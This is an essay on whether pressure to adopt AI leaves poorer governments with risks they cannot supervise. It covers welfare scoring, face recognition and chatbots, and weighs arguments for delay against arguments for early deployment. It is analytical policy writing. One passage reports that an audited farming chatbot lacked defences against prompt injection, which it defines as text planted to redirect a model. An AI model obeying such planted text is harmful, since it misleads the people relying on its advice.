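# Whether Pressure to Deploy AI Shifts Risk onto Governments Least Able to Supervise It

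## What it means for AI risk to shift onto a weaker government

Governments use artificial intelligence to decide who qualifies for welfare payments, to check identities, and to answer questions from patients, pupils and farmers. Many of the governments now adopting these systems are short of money, technical staff and working regulators, but development banks, donor states, technology companies and their own politicians urge them to move quickly. Critics argue that this pressure leaves governments to bear the consequences of failures they can neither detect nor correct. Defenders reply that the services AI would replace are often so poor that waiting does more harm. Others blame weak courts and legislatures, whatever the technology.

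Few of these systems have had any outside check. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite 234 known algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Their organisation, Eticas, sells such audits and so has an interest in the shortage. The count also misses any work that governments kept private, but the gap is very wide even with these caveats.

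In a hypothetical case, a ministry of social affairs in a low-income country employs two people who can work with data. A foreign foundation offers the ministry a system that decides which households qualify for a cash benefit, and offers to pay the software company's fees for two years. The minister accepts, on condition that payments under the new system begin before an election seven months away. A local contractor loads the ministry's nine-year-old household register into the system and switches it on. In the first month, the system rejects a widow because the register still lists her late husband's wages. The clerk at the district office can see the rejection on his screen but not the reason for it, and he has no way to reverse it.

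The ministry is the buyer, although it paid nothing. The software company is the provider and the foundation is the funder. The contractor is the deployer because it puts the system into use. If the ministry's own staff had run the system, the ministry would have been both buyer and deployer. The widow signed none of the agreements. "Deployment pressure" means the money, deadlines, bargaining or argument that leads a government to launch a system earlier or more widely than it can supervise. In this case, some of the pressure came from abroad and some from the minister.

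### Capacity, supervision and accountability

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through staff, money, records and working procedures. *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, by Savoia and Sen, takes a similar definition from the economists Besley and Persson, who define it as the institutional capability to carry out policies that deliver benefits and services. Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) leaves democracy out of its definition of governance so that researchers can test whether the two go together. Under that definition, an authoritarian regime can be well governed. The paper also warns against giving a whole country one grade, and cites a study that measured capacity separately in more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies and found some far better than a national average would suggest. For AI, it is usually right to assess capacity by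 agency, because a country's central bank may have the statisticians that its welfare ministry lacks.

Supervising an AI system means being able to test it before use, monitor it in use, correct its errors and stop it. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025) lists some of the skills involved, including choosing and customising a system, analysing its security and privacy requirements, and auditing its algorithms. These skills are narrower than general administrative ability, so a ministry that has paid pensions on time for decades may have none of them.

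Money does not guarantee supervision either. *Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) discusses Iraq and its Kurdistan Region, which have resources and established institutions but suffered repeated drone and missile attacks in early 2026. The region's digital payroll programme serves more than 800,000 people. Aqrawi-Whitcomb asks whether, if the ministry added AI to the programme, anyone could still question, pause or override a decision when records were incomplete and a strike had cut the connection.

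A country's AI laws are a poor guide to its ability to supervise AI. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, examined 135 countries and found evidence of implementation for 55% of the AI policy frameworks in force, and for 45% in developing economies. The researchers relied on public documents, so these figures leave out any implementation that ministries did not publicize. In Bangladesh, a 2026 policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, forecast in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that the new data authority will begin with only about a dozen officials, most of them with no background in machine learning.

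Accountability is the power of courts, auditors, ombudsmen, legislatures and the press to make a government explain and repair its decisions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the eligibility formula would not be enough, because publication alone does not oblige anyone to examine it. An ombudsman who cannot impose a fine may still be enough if parliament acts on the findings. Accountability in this sense works after the fact, so a court can order the ministry to restore the widow's benefit, but only supervision could have caught the old wage record before launch.

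These abilities do not rise and fall with income. The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) includes a score for constraints on government, covering checks by legislatures, courts, auditors, ombudsmen and the media. Malawi, a low-income country, ranks 57th of 143 on that score and 82nd on regulatory enforcement, according to the World Justice Project's *Malawi Ranks 71 out of 143* (2025). Hungary, a high-income member of the European Union, ranks 79th overall, eight places below Malawi, and Euronews (2025) reported that it had declined on all eight of the index's factors, including constraints on government. The two countries' overall scores are close (0.52 for Malawi and 0.50 for Hungary) and rest on surveys, and Malawi's judicial checks also weakened that year. But if wealth brought accountability, Hungary should score clearly higher than Malawi, given the large difference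 in income.

Across all countries, weak accountability is hard to separate from weak government capacity. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) score accountability and government effectiveness separately, but note that their six measures of governance tend to rise together, partly because some of the same surveys feed more than one measure. In many countries where an AI system fails, there will therefore have been both too few staff to supervise it and courts reluctant to act, and case evidence is needed to tell which mattered.

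### Three technologies sold as "AI"

The widow's case involved a predictive score. Other ministries buy face recognition or chatbots, which are also called AI, and each type of system fails differently.

To build a predictive score, a developer takes past records, chooses an outcome to predict, and fits a formula that turns recorded traits into a number. The agency then sets a cut-off. A simple example is a proxy means test, like the one used to set health premiums in Kenya, which estimates a household's income from visible traits such as roof material or radio ownership. Moving the cut-off to reduce exclusion errors (eligible people turned away) increases inclusion errors (ineligible people let in), and vice versa. The choice of outcome can matter more than the cut-off. An Eticas audit of a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country found that the developers wanted to identify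 children whose rights were at risk but trained the model to predict entry into a programme that separates children from their families. They chose that outcome because the model predicted it best. The model missed children whom the agency had never reached.

Biometric matching converts a fingerprint, iris or face into a numerical template and measures how closely it resembles a stored one. A one-to-one check verifies that a claimant is who she says she is, and it typically does harm by turning away a genuine claimant. A one-to-many search compares one face with a whole database, so false matches increase with the size of the database. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million records produces about ten. A supervisor has to watch how the system is used as well as how accurate it is. In Buenos Aires, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount, the law restricted a face-recognition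 system to a list of fugitives. Court-ordered examiners found that its operators had run queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the system was declared unconstitutional in 2022. Finding those queries required the system's query records and a court willing to order their examination, because no accuracy test would have revealed them.

Generative models produce text or images. A chatbot generates its answer a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. It has no cut-off and no fixed list of outputs, so it has no single error rate, and its wrong advice on fertiliser reads as fluently as its right advice. Eticas reviewed one such system, which gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The developers had tested its answers against prepared questions, but they had no structured defence against prompt injection (text planted to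 redirect the model) and no plan for AI-specific incidents. Several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service, so Eticas had to ask who would be responsible for a mistake that reached a farmer.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are mostly generative. If a clinic got a frontier chatbot early, that is therefore no evidence of when welfare scoring or face recognition reached the same country.

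### Four claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about AI in poorer countries often run together four claims:

1. Weaker governments receive AI before stronger ones do.
2. They receive it before they can supervise it.
3. Outsiders cause this.
4. Outsiders owe them something.

A government can be the last in the world to buy face recognition and still employ nobody who can test it. Rich governments fall behind too. Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the European Union's 27 members had formally designated enforcement bodies under its AI Act, for which the deadline was August 2025. AI that arrives early can still be supervised. Eticas worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, to assess thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, most of them at an early stage, when problems were easier to fix. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields, the advice included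 anonymising farmers' records before any public release. The reviews were light and developers didn't have to act on them, but they provided an outside check before the designs were final.

Causation is harder to establish than timing. Without the foundation in the invented case, the election would still be seven months away, and the minister might have bought a cheaper system from someone else. Before blaming outsiders, one would want to know who set the date, who wrote the terms, and whether the ministry could have refused without losing other aid. A government may be formally free to refuse but unable to do so in practice. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, argues that many developing countries lack bargaining power because they must regulate technology they depend on and cannot yet replace.

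Outsiders' obligations depend only partly on what they caused. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their money, mainly because funders have leverage. They argue that a small number of institutions stand behind most of the consequential AI in these regions. That reason would hold even if governments had asked for every system themselves. Conversely, a company might contribute to a premature launch but owe little for it if it had disclosed the error rates and offered a pilot, and a well-advised ministry had still chosen the earlier date.

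### A test for a risk shift

A risk shift leaves a possible loss with a party less able to detect, correct or bear it than the party that pressed for the system. To show that one occurred, three things must be true of a particular system:

- The system arrived before supervision did.
- A better-placed party pressed for it or gained from it.
- The loss fell on the buyer or its citizens.

Supervision is judged as of launch day, so a ministry that hires auditors two years later still launched without them. "Gained" includes benefits other than fees, such as a reference customer for a company or votes for a minister. Before a failure, the contract shows who would pay for repairs and compensation. After one, the record of payments shows who did. If the software company had reinstated the widow and paid her arrears at its own expense, much of the loss would have moved back to the company, however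 reckless the launch. If supervision was missing but no better-placed party pressed for deployment or gained from it, the case is one of bad administration and no risk has shifted.

On the available evidence, the child-welfare model meets two of the test's three conditions, but pressure to deploy it early remains unproved. The model used 280 variables about 3.9 million children and each month suggested alerts for the 5% with the highest estimated risk. Its reported area under the ROC curve was 0.94, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above one who was not. At the threshold that triggered alerts, however, it caught 73% of the children who were separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom its developers had left out of both training and testing. Eticas found defects that the institutions running the model had not identified, which is good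 evidence that the system arrived before adequate supervision. The errors fell on children and their families. An international institution had funded the model, but funding alone does not prove that it pushed for an early launch, and the same institution prompted the audit. The commissioning institutions never published the audit report, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone corrected the defects.

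### What would have happened without the system

Even a proven risk shift leaves open whether people ended up worse off. That depends on what the government would have done otherwise.

According to the audit's figures, about 3 children in every 1,000 entered the separation programme, or 300 in every 100,000. Among those 100,000, the model would flag 5,000 children, catching about 219 of the 300 and missing about 81. Roughly 4 in every 100 flagged children would later be separated. That rate is low, but choosing 5,000 children at random would catch only 15 of the 300. The alternative to the model, however, was presumably the referrals that childhood offices already received from schools, police and relatives, so the model helped only if it found children whom those referrals would have missed.

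A new system can also reduce errors overall while shifting risk onto people the old one served. Suppose that village committees used to leave out 300 of every 1,000 households that qualified for the invented ministry's benefit, and that the new system leaves out 250. The ministry can truthfully report fewer exclusion errors. But suppose also that 170 of the households the committees left out now receive the benefit, while 120 that used to receive it have lost it. The widow is among the 120. She could once have argued her case before the committee, but now she faces a clerk who cannot change the system's decision.

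The right baseline is sometimes another choice the ministry could have made, such as buying a worse product or launching the same one a year later with trained staff. A minister who says the system is better than the committees and a critic who says it is worse than a careful launch may both be right. Settling such disputes requires measurements from before the launch. Galdon Clavell and Magaard urge evaluators of AI to adopt this practice from development economics, where baselines and comparison groups are routine. A ministry with two data staff and seven months will seldom have counted the committees' mistakes before the system replaced them.

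## The case that pressure to deploy shifts risk onto weaker institutions

In *Developing economies should not rush AI automation*, Doumba (2026) argues that the main danger for many developing countries is adopting AI too early. Doumba, Gabon's minister of digital economy, writes as a buyer of AI. He calls the danger "premature automation", after the economist Dani Rodrik's "premature deindustrialization", in which developing countries lose factory jobs before they get the full growth that manufacturing can bring. Part of his argument is that about 12 million young Africans enter the labour market each year and only three million find formal jobs, so automating offices could remove posts before other jobs appear.

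He also writes that "errors scale, and bias hardens" where governments keep registers on paper and payment systems are fragmented. He says that automated systems have already turned away eligible people because the underlying registers were incomplete, and that governments introduced decision tools before anyone could appeal the decisions. He names no country, but welfare formulas in Jordan and Kenya have drawn similar complaints.

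Aqrawi-Whitcomb asks whether institutions under stress are having to adopt AI first and govern it later, and warns of a divide "in which those least able to absorb harm carry the greatest risk". The human rights group Privacy International makes a related complaint about public money in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, which compares AI with fossil fuels, another industry that governments subsidised before they held it to account. Its examples come from Britain, the European Union and the United States, so they support the claim that governments buy AI faster than they supervise it, but not that weaker governments suffer more.

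Neither Doumba nor Aqrawi-Whitcomb wants poorer governments to go without AI. Doumba proposes that they first digitise their records, then connect their databases, then run pilots, and only then automate decisions. He thinks latecomers can even benefit from following this order, and cites Pix, Brazil's state-backed payment system.

### From the launch to the loss

In the hypothetical ministry of social affairs, the chain begins with two data staff facing a long queue of applicants. A ministry this strained has more to gain from automation than a well-staffed one, and less time to examine the system it is getting.

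Outside money then pays for the launch. The foundation covers two years of software fees, but nobody has budgeted for the home visits needed to keep the household register up to date. If one household in twenty has a change each year that affects its eligibility, such as a death or a new job, about 37% of the records are wrong on launch day, after nine years without an update. About 43% are wrong when the foundation's money runs out. Evidence that this happens to real projects is suggestive at best. The Communication Initiative, summarising research on information systems in developing countries, describes "sustainability failures", in which a project collapses after a year or two. The end of a grant could cause such a collapse, but so could the departure of a project's only good engineer.

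At launch the ministry disbands the village committees, since paying for two procedures looks wasteful. While the committees still met, a family wrongly rejected might have waited a few extra weeks. Once they are gone, nobody local can correct the mistake, and the ministry has no earlier procedure to return to if it wants to switch the system off. Aqrawi-Whitcomb similarly argues that a government can insist on safeguards before it signs a contract, but loses that leverage once payroll or emergency services depend on the system.

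The errors are hard to see from the capital. A payment list includes every household that received money, so the ministry can find inclusion errors fairly cheaply by having an auditor visit a sample and identify households that should not have been paid. The list omits households that should have received money but did not, so the ministry will miss most of these exclusion errors unless it pays for a survey of people outside the programme.

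By this point the company has collected its fees, the foundation has reported a successful launch, and the widow has lost her income. This explanation is appealing partly because it does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith. Each party did what its agreement required, but no agreement made anyone responsible for people the system wrongly rejected.

### Premature load bearing

Development researchers described much of this pattern before welfare ministries were buying AI. In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) asked how governments can spend decades on reform and still fail to carry out their own policies. One answer they give is "premature load bearing", or giving an organisation tasks before it can perform them. They compare it to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge, so that the scaffolding collapses and the builders have to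 start again.

The model separates an organisation's performance in ideal conditions from the stress it can take before performance drops. Stress here means the gap between what benefits an official personally and what the rules require. A high import tariff with many exemptions creates much more stress than a low, uniform one, because importers will pay to avoid the high tariff and customs officers can easily misclassify goods. When the stress exceeds what the organisation can bear, officials may stop applying the rules altogether, partly because each one's conduct depends on what colleagues do. Some organisations then settle into a new purpose, such as collecting bribes.

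By this definition, AI could both lighten the load and add to it. Software that calculates eligibility takes the decision away from a clerk whom a neighbour might bribe, so it may reduce stress at the counter. But it also creates work for people who gain little by doing it well. Somebody has to keep the register current, and an analyst who discovers a high exclusion rate three weeks before an election has good reason to keep quiet. The theory therefore predicts trouble mainly where automation moves the burden onto a few staff who have reasons to ignore problems.

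Pritchett and colleagues also explain why such failures persist. When a policy fails, governments and donors tend to respond with a better policy, more training or more money. But if the task is far beyond what the organisation can handle, it may keep failing even after its skills improve greatly. Another common response is to "cocoon" a project by giving it separate staff and funds. Cocooned projects often succeed, but they use too many scarce staff or too much money to become routine. A welfare pilot run by a foundation's own engineers would be cocooned in this way, so its error rate would be a poor guide to what the ministry could achieve alone.

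The theory has less evidence than its popularity in development circles might suggest. On one ten-point measure of the quality of government, Haiti scored 1.5 in 2008. The twenty fastest-improving countries gained about 0.116 points a year, and at that pace Haiti would need some 25 years to reach the median developing country. The researchers say such figures "just illustrate (not demonstrate, not prove, not settle)" their point, and they call the idea of sudden collapse under stress a conjecture. Their opening cases are Indian schools, Mozambican public finance and Cambodian land administration. Supervising one AI system is a much narrower task than running a state, so a ministry might train a competent team in a few years even if the whole civil service took decades to improve. The theory is a good reason to expect overload, but a minister can't use it to work out how long to wait.

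### Isomorphic mimicry and Bangladesh's draft AI policy

Pritchett and colleagues also describe "isomorphic mimicry", a term they take from the sociology of organisations. An organisation keeps its legitimacy by copying the form of a successful one without doing what the successful one does. They argue that donors encourage this because counting laws passed and money spent is easier than showing that services improved. Copying is sometimes harmless or even useful. Their example is handwashing, which can prevent infection even among people who don't know why it works.

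Bangladesh's interim government published a draft AI policy in January 2026. A ministry press release, carried in DigiBangla Tech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026), linked the draft to guidance from the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and ASEAN. Its framework also draws on the European Union's AI Act, according to Wasif (2026) in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*. The policy would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk and ban those in the top tier. High-risk uses, such as health care and policing, would need an algorithmic impact assessment (a study of likely harms). An independent committee would audit systems for bias and could recommend suspending them, according to Hasan in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*.

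Few of the institutions behind these rules are ready. Wasif reports that the agency meant to coordinate the policy was not yet operational, and that the oversight committee needed an Act of Parliament that nobody had drafted. Almost nothing in Bangladesh's previous AI strategy, from 2019–20, had materialised. Chowdhury and Das count seven proposed regulatory bodies and say that new regulators in the country start with officials on temporary assignment from other ministries. Under the draft, such officials could soon be judging impact assessments from hospitals and police forces, a fairly clear case of premature load bearing. Rwanda's AI policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years, but the government had raised only $1.2 million of that by 2023. Neither Rwanda nor Ghana had opened its promised AI office by April 2026.

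But the Bangladeshi draft may not be mimicry. SOAS, a university in London, reports that one of its doctoral researchers drafted it with leading national experts. The bans on mass surveillance and social scoring also have a domestic history. Wasif recounts that the previous government widely used its Digital Security Act to arrest journalists and silence opponents. The draft would also leave much of the oversight to existing ministries, as the World Bank recommends for countries with few regulators.

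The haste had domestic causes too, since the interim government faced an election on 12 February. An official quoted in MEA Tech Watch's *Govt prepares combined legal framework on data protection* (2026) said the government had prepared its related data laws "within a short period", consulting the World Bank and the European Union among others, but consultation isn't the same as pressure. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* calls the wider programme of digital laws overly rushed, but its main objection is that they largely reproduce the centralised control of earlier Bangladeshi governments, which would make the problem mainly domestic rather than imported.

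The new government was still preparing the policy in July 2026 (The Financial Express, 2026). For now, Bangladesh's government is promising more supervision than it can staff. This would become a case of mimicry if ministers cited the new bodies as a reason to deploy AI while those bodies did nothing. Chowdhury and Das have a similar fear, that an unenforceable policy leads citizens to believe they have protection that does not exist.

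Hasan reports that one clause in the draft makes deployers of high-risk AI liable for harm regardless of intent. This could help a wrongly rejected claimant, who would not have to prove that anyone meant to exclude her. But a ministry that runs its own system is the deployer, so unless its contract says otherwise, the state could have to pay compensation for a fault in a product it had no means of testing.

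### Designs that do not fit

Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in developing countries, argues in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) that projects fail because the gap between their design and conditions on the ground is too large. The invented ministry's system was designed for an office with current records and a clerk who could correct mistakes, and the ministry had neither.

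Heeks, in *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, identifies three situations where the gap is likely to be large. "Country context" gaps occur when a government imports a system built for another country. "Hard-soft" gaps occur when a technically rational design conflicts with office politics and habit. "Private-public" gaps occur when an agency adopts a system made for companies. A foreign firm's credit-scoring model, adapted to select welfare recipients, could have all three gaps.

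His remedy is local improvisation, in which the people using a system adapt it to their circumstances. AI may make this harder. A clerk with a paper form can write "husband died in March" in the margin and ask a supervisor to look again, but the widow's clerk couldn't do this. If the district office can't alter the software, the gap stays as wide as it was at launch.

*Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reports Heeks's estimate that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. A total failure was a system that nobody put into use or that its users abandoned at once. A partial failure missed major goals or had significant undesirable results. Heeks is best known for these failure rates, which writers on digital government still repeat.

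These numbers are weak evidence for a risk shift. They are estimates from 2003, before governments used the kinds of AI now on sale. Governance Now, an Indian publication, gives the same three percentages, but it credits them to "a World Bank study" and so is not independent corroboration. The categories also fit the question poorly. A system that nobody switched on wastes money but does not reject claimants, so the 35% is largely irrelevant. The 50% includes the harm that critics of early deployment worry about, but also projects that merely missed their targets.

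Most importantly, Heeks's failure rates include no comparison with rich countries. *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, from the University of Manchester's Development Informatics Group, describes Britain's £12.4 billion programme to computerise its health service as quite possibly the world's largest e-government failure. It classes the programme as a partial failure and adds that people might judge it a success in five or ten years. Kissaka's later review of research on failed projects in developing countries traced the failures to 181 root causes. The most common types were poor specification of what the system had to do and poor project management, neither of which is peculiar to poor countries. Heeks's explanation for failure is more useful here than the rates, because an evaluator can check a design against local conditions before launch.

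### What would count against the view

If this view is right, similar AI systems should do more harm in agencies with less capacity to run them. A fair test would compare agencies that do similar work, such as two welfare ministries using household scores. If Pritchett and colleagues are right that overloaded agencies collapse suddenly, harm should jump at some level of overload rather than climb steadily.

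Harm should also increase with outside pressure. Among equally weak agencies, those that launched to meet a funder's deadline should reject more eligible people than those that chose their own date. Researchers would have to separate this effect from that of capacity, because donors do much of their work where governments are weak. If systems that ministers demanded for their own reasons fail just as badly, outside pressure is not to blame, even if weak capacity still matters. Errors should also grow after external funding ends, as registers go out of date and contractors leave.

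It would count heavily against this view if strong agencies caused as much harm with similar systems, or if weak agencies that launched early under pressure made fewer mistakes than they had with their old procedures. Counting known scandals can't settle either question, because more errors are found where there are more journalists and auditors. Researchers would get better evidence by surveying households whether or not they receive the benefit and independently working out who should have qualified.

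## The case that waiting would harm weaker states more

Unlike the widow in the hypothetical ministry, who lost a benefit she already had, many people in poorer countries have no benefit to lose and no doctor within reach when they fall ill. If a government postpones an AI system, they may continue to have no service at all. Supporters of early adoption argue that going without often does more harm than an imperfect system would.

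The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. In its foreword, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI "a lifeline" to grasp "before it slips away". The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, makes a similar case in *Delivering AI Impact* (2026). In May 2026, officials from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa discussed the question with companies and academics at Wilton Park, a conference centre owned by Britain's Foreign Office. According to Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), the danger of not adopting AI is "comparable to the risks of deployment" where public services are already under strain.

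Some of these supporters would gain from faster adoption. Google, which sells AI and cloud computing to governments, was a partner in the Wilton Park dialogue, and one of its employees worked on the report, which recommends "cloud-first" policies. Google's global head of public policy also sat on the World Bank report's advisory panel, alongside ministers and independent experts. The Institute advises governments on technology and has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle. These interests don't make the supporters wrong, but the Wilton Park report offers no estimate of either risk to support the word "comparable". It gives its author's reading of the discussion, not a position the governments agreed on.

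### Why delay may cost weak states more

Low-income countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists in total, about one per million people, compared with 104 per million in high-income countries. Software that reads chest X-rays saves a specialist some time in a London hospital, but it is far more useful in a district with no specialist, where it may provide the only reading a patient ever gets. The argument weakens if the district also lacks the care a patient needs after the scan. The World Bank warns that wider access at one stage of care can create bottlenecks at the next. For example, a scan that finds tuberculosis does little for a patient whose clinic has no drugs to treat it.

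Other services exist but work badly. A clerk who demands a bribe before approving a pension turns away everyone who can't pay, and no audit counts those people as exclusion errors. Using software to approve pensions removes the clerk's opportunity to demand a bribe, although the people who control the software's records can still demand one.

Poorer states may also be able to build more cheaply. A rich country's pension agency has to connect AI to decades-old software and keep that software running during the change. An agency that never bought the old software avoids those costs. Supporters call this "leapfrogging", and their usual example is countries that adopted mobile phones without first laying landlines to every village. The Tony Blair Institute adds that Germany and Japan did not lead the first wave of industrial invention but caught up by adopting proven technologies. It says they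 did so, however, by reorganising the state, standardising administration and investing in skills, which is close to what Doumba wants governments to do before they automate. An office without old software often has no digital records either, and governments told the World Bank that poor or missing data was the most common barrier to using AI.

Supporters also argue that agencies learn by using new systems. Kenya's courts introduced a digital platform, Cadaster, to manage mediation cases. The judiciary found from the platform's data that assigning mediators by hand was causing bottlenecks, so it worked with researchers on an algorithm that suggests a mediator for each case. Pritchett and colleagues would expect the opposite where a task is far beyond an organisation's ability. The outcome probably depends on whether someone who can fix errors finds out about them. Kenyan court officers make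 the final choice of mediator and can reject a bad suggestion, which the widow's clerk could not do. Learning also requires measurement, and more than half of the agencies in a World Bank survey had no way to evaluate performance.

Waiting doesn't necessarily keep AI out of government. Participants at Wilton Park said officials were already using AI informally, which they called "shadow AI". If a ministry formally postpones AI, its staff may end up using tools that nobody has tested. This is a good reason to give them an approved chatbot, but only a weak reason to automate welfare decisions, because individual officials can't introduce a national scoring system on their own.

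Gill also argues that the opportunity won't last. He writes that Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. India spent most of that period under British rule, so late adoption can't explain the whole gap. A better reason for haste is that poorer countries rely on adapting open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the open share of notable new models has fallen since 2020. Even so, the World Bank, in an earlier report on digital progress in 2025, told governments to balance the risk of delay against that of "premature, misallocated investment".

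### What the World Bank has measured and what it forecasts

The World Bank's most quoted claim is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The press release for its report, titled *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), adds the condition that governments must act swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Two months earlier, Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) had reported that, according to a World Bank outlook, the poorest countries had little capacity to build the necessary infrastructure and skills.

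The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth or improves services at scale "is hard to find". In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies, a gain three times as large in percentage points. The Bank attributes most of the gap in expected productivity gains to slower adoption in poorer countries, and treats this as a reason for them to adopt AI sooner.

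The Bank's evidence on particular services is more useful. Farmers are severely short of advice. In Nigeria, one public adviser serves 5,000 to 10,000 of them. Ama Krushi, a phone advice service in the Indian state of Odisha, can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer a year, compared with $30–35 for advice in person. A randomised trial found better harvests, less severe crop loss and benefits worth nine to fifteen times the cost. But the service began in 2018 and added AI later, so the trial may be better evidence for cheap phone advice than for AI. Users of Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it. The Bank warns, however, that farmers who sign up may be better managers anyway.

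In medicine, the best results come from software that reads images. Clinics in Bangladesh with AI screening for diabetic eye disease examined 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients followed up referrals more often when AI graded their scans than when they had to wait for a human grader. These are gains in screening and follow-up, and may not have saved anyone's sight. The value also varies by place. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, tuberculosis software was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists, but in Nigerian lung-health camps, adding it to symptom checks found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. Trials of chatbots that advise health workers have had mixed results, and the World Bank calls that use "not yet a priority". It found only 17 studies, out of nearly 10,000 on AI in health care, that tested frontline tools in poorly resourced settings and measured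 their effect on health, quality of care or efficiency.

The legal example mixes a measured result with a forecast. Finding a mediator in Kenya used to take up to ten days, and most cases now get one within a day. The report's overview says the algorithm has also raised the chances of successful mediation, but a later chapter describes this as an expected gain of up to 8%. The report also says a cash scheme in Togo cut exclusion errors by "421 percent", a misprint for 4–21%.

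In education, thirty sessions of AI tutoring raised results by an average of 0.12 standard deviations across six studies. The World Bank converts this to about half a year of schooling, assuming that pupils in poorer countries need 4.7 years of ordinary lessons to gain one standard deviation. This modest effect looks large partly because those pupils learn so little in school, though supporters could fairly reply that this is why the tutoring is worth having. However, ten of the seventeen estimates behind the average come from the United States, six of them from a programme that also uses human tutors.

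The farming and court examples have an advantage over welfare scoring because the person receiving the output can ignore it. A farmer can disregard advice on when to plant, and a court officer can choose another mediator, but a family rejected for welfare can't disregard the decision.

### When a tool that errs beats a service that reaches half

In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people need an eye examination each year. A visiting nurse examines 500 of them and is always right, while the other 500 see nobody. An AI tool could examine all 1,000 but would be wrong in 10% of cases. If it replaced the nurse, 900 people would get the right answer instead of 500.

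But a wrong answer can be worse than none, since a patient whom the tool wrongly clears may stop seeking help. Count a right answer as 1, no examination as 0 and a wrong answer as −*h*, where *h* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The nurse scores 500 and the tool scores 900 − 100*h*, so the tool is better if *h* is below 4. Other arrangements have different thresholds:

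| Arrangement | Right answers | Wrong answers | Not examined | Better than the nurse alone if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 500 | 0 | 500 | – |
| Tool replaces nurse | 900 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Tool replaces nurse but reaches only 550 people | 495 | 55 | 450 | Never better |
| Tool replaces nurse, and appeals correct 60 errors | 960 | 40 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Nurse stays, and tool examines the other 500 | 950 | 50 | 0 | 9 |

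Poor reach alone can reverse the result. If the tool reaches fewer than about 556 people, perhaps because it needs a smartphone or a reliable connection, it gives fewer right answers than the nurse. But the example overstates the nurse's accuracy. If she also erred in 10% of cases, the tool would be better whenever *h* was below 9.

The totals also don't show who bears the errors. If the tool replaces the nurse and its errors fall evenly, 50 of her former patients now get a wrong answer. If it works badly for patients like hers, as many as 100 could. Keeping the nurse protects all of them, so the case for AI is much stronger where it adds to a service than where it replaces one. Appeals help too, but only when the correction arrives in time. A ministry can pay arrears to a family it wrongly rejected, but a clinic can't restore sight that a patient lost while waiting for a second opinion.

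Suppose the district could wait a year, train its staff and then replace the nurse with a tool that errs in only 5% of cases. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, waiting loses 400 right answers in the first year and gains 50 in each later year, so it takes eight more years to make up the loss. If *h* is 2, waiting loses the equivalent of 200 right answers in the first year and then gains 150 a year, so it takes another 16 months. Both calculations assume that a district that launches early never reduces its error rate. If it could cut its errors to 5% within a year of launching, waiting would gain nothing.

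### Harms that nobody records

The main objection to this case is that the benefits it cites are mostly forecasts, while the harms of AI are on record. Supporters can reply that the harms of having no service are rarely counted. When a welfare system wrongly rejects a family, it leaves a dated decision and sometimes a court file. Tuberculosis is curable but kills more than a million people a year, and if nobody diagnosed the patient, there is no decision to appeal and no company to sue. A government that looks only at recorded AI failures will therefore underestimate the harm of waiting.

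The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how many of those deaths AI would prevent, since some patients lack drugs or transport as well as a diagnosis. The harms of AI are also undercounted, because exclusion errors often go unseen. Uncounted harm is a reason to measure the effects of both waiting and deploying, but it can't by itself show that a ministry should launch this year.

Supporters also ask for many of the safeguards that critics want. Wilton Park recommends that every AI-supported decision have an accountable human owner, that citizens be able to appeal, and that projects include money for evaluation and a "kill switch" from the start. It advises governments to build these safeguards as they deploy, without waiting for perfect rules. The invented ministry could name an owner and keep its village committees to hear appeals, but with two data staff it would probably need outsiders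 for the evaluation.

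## The case that poor accountability, not poor capacity, causes the harm

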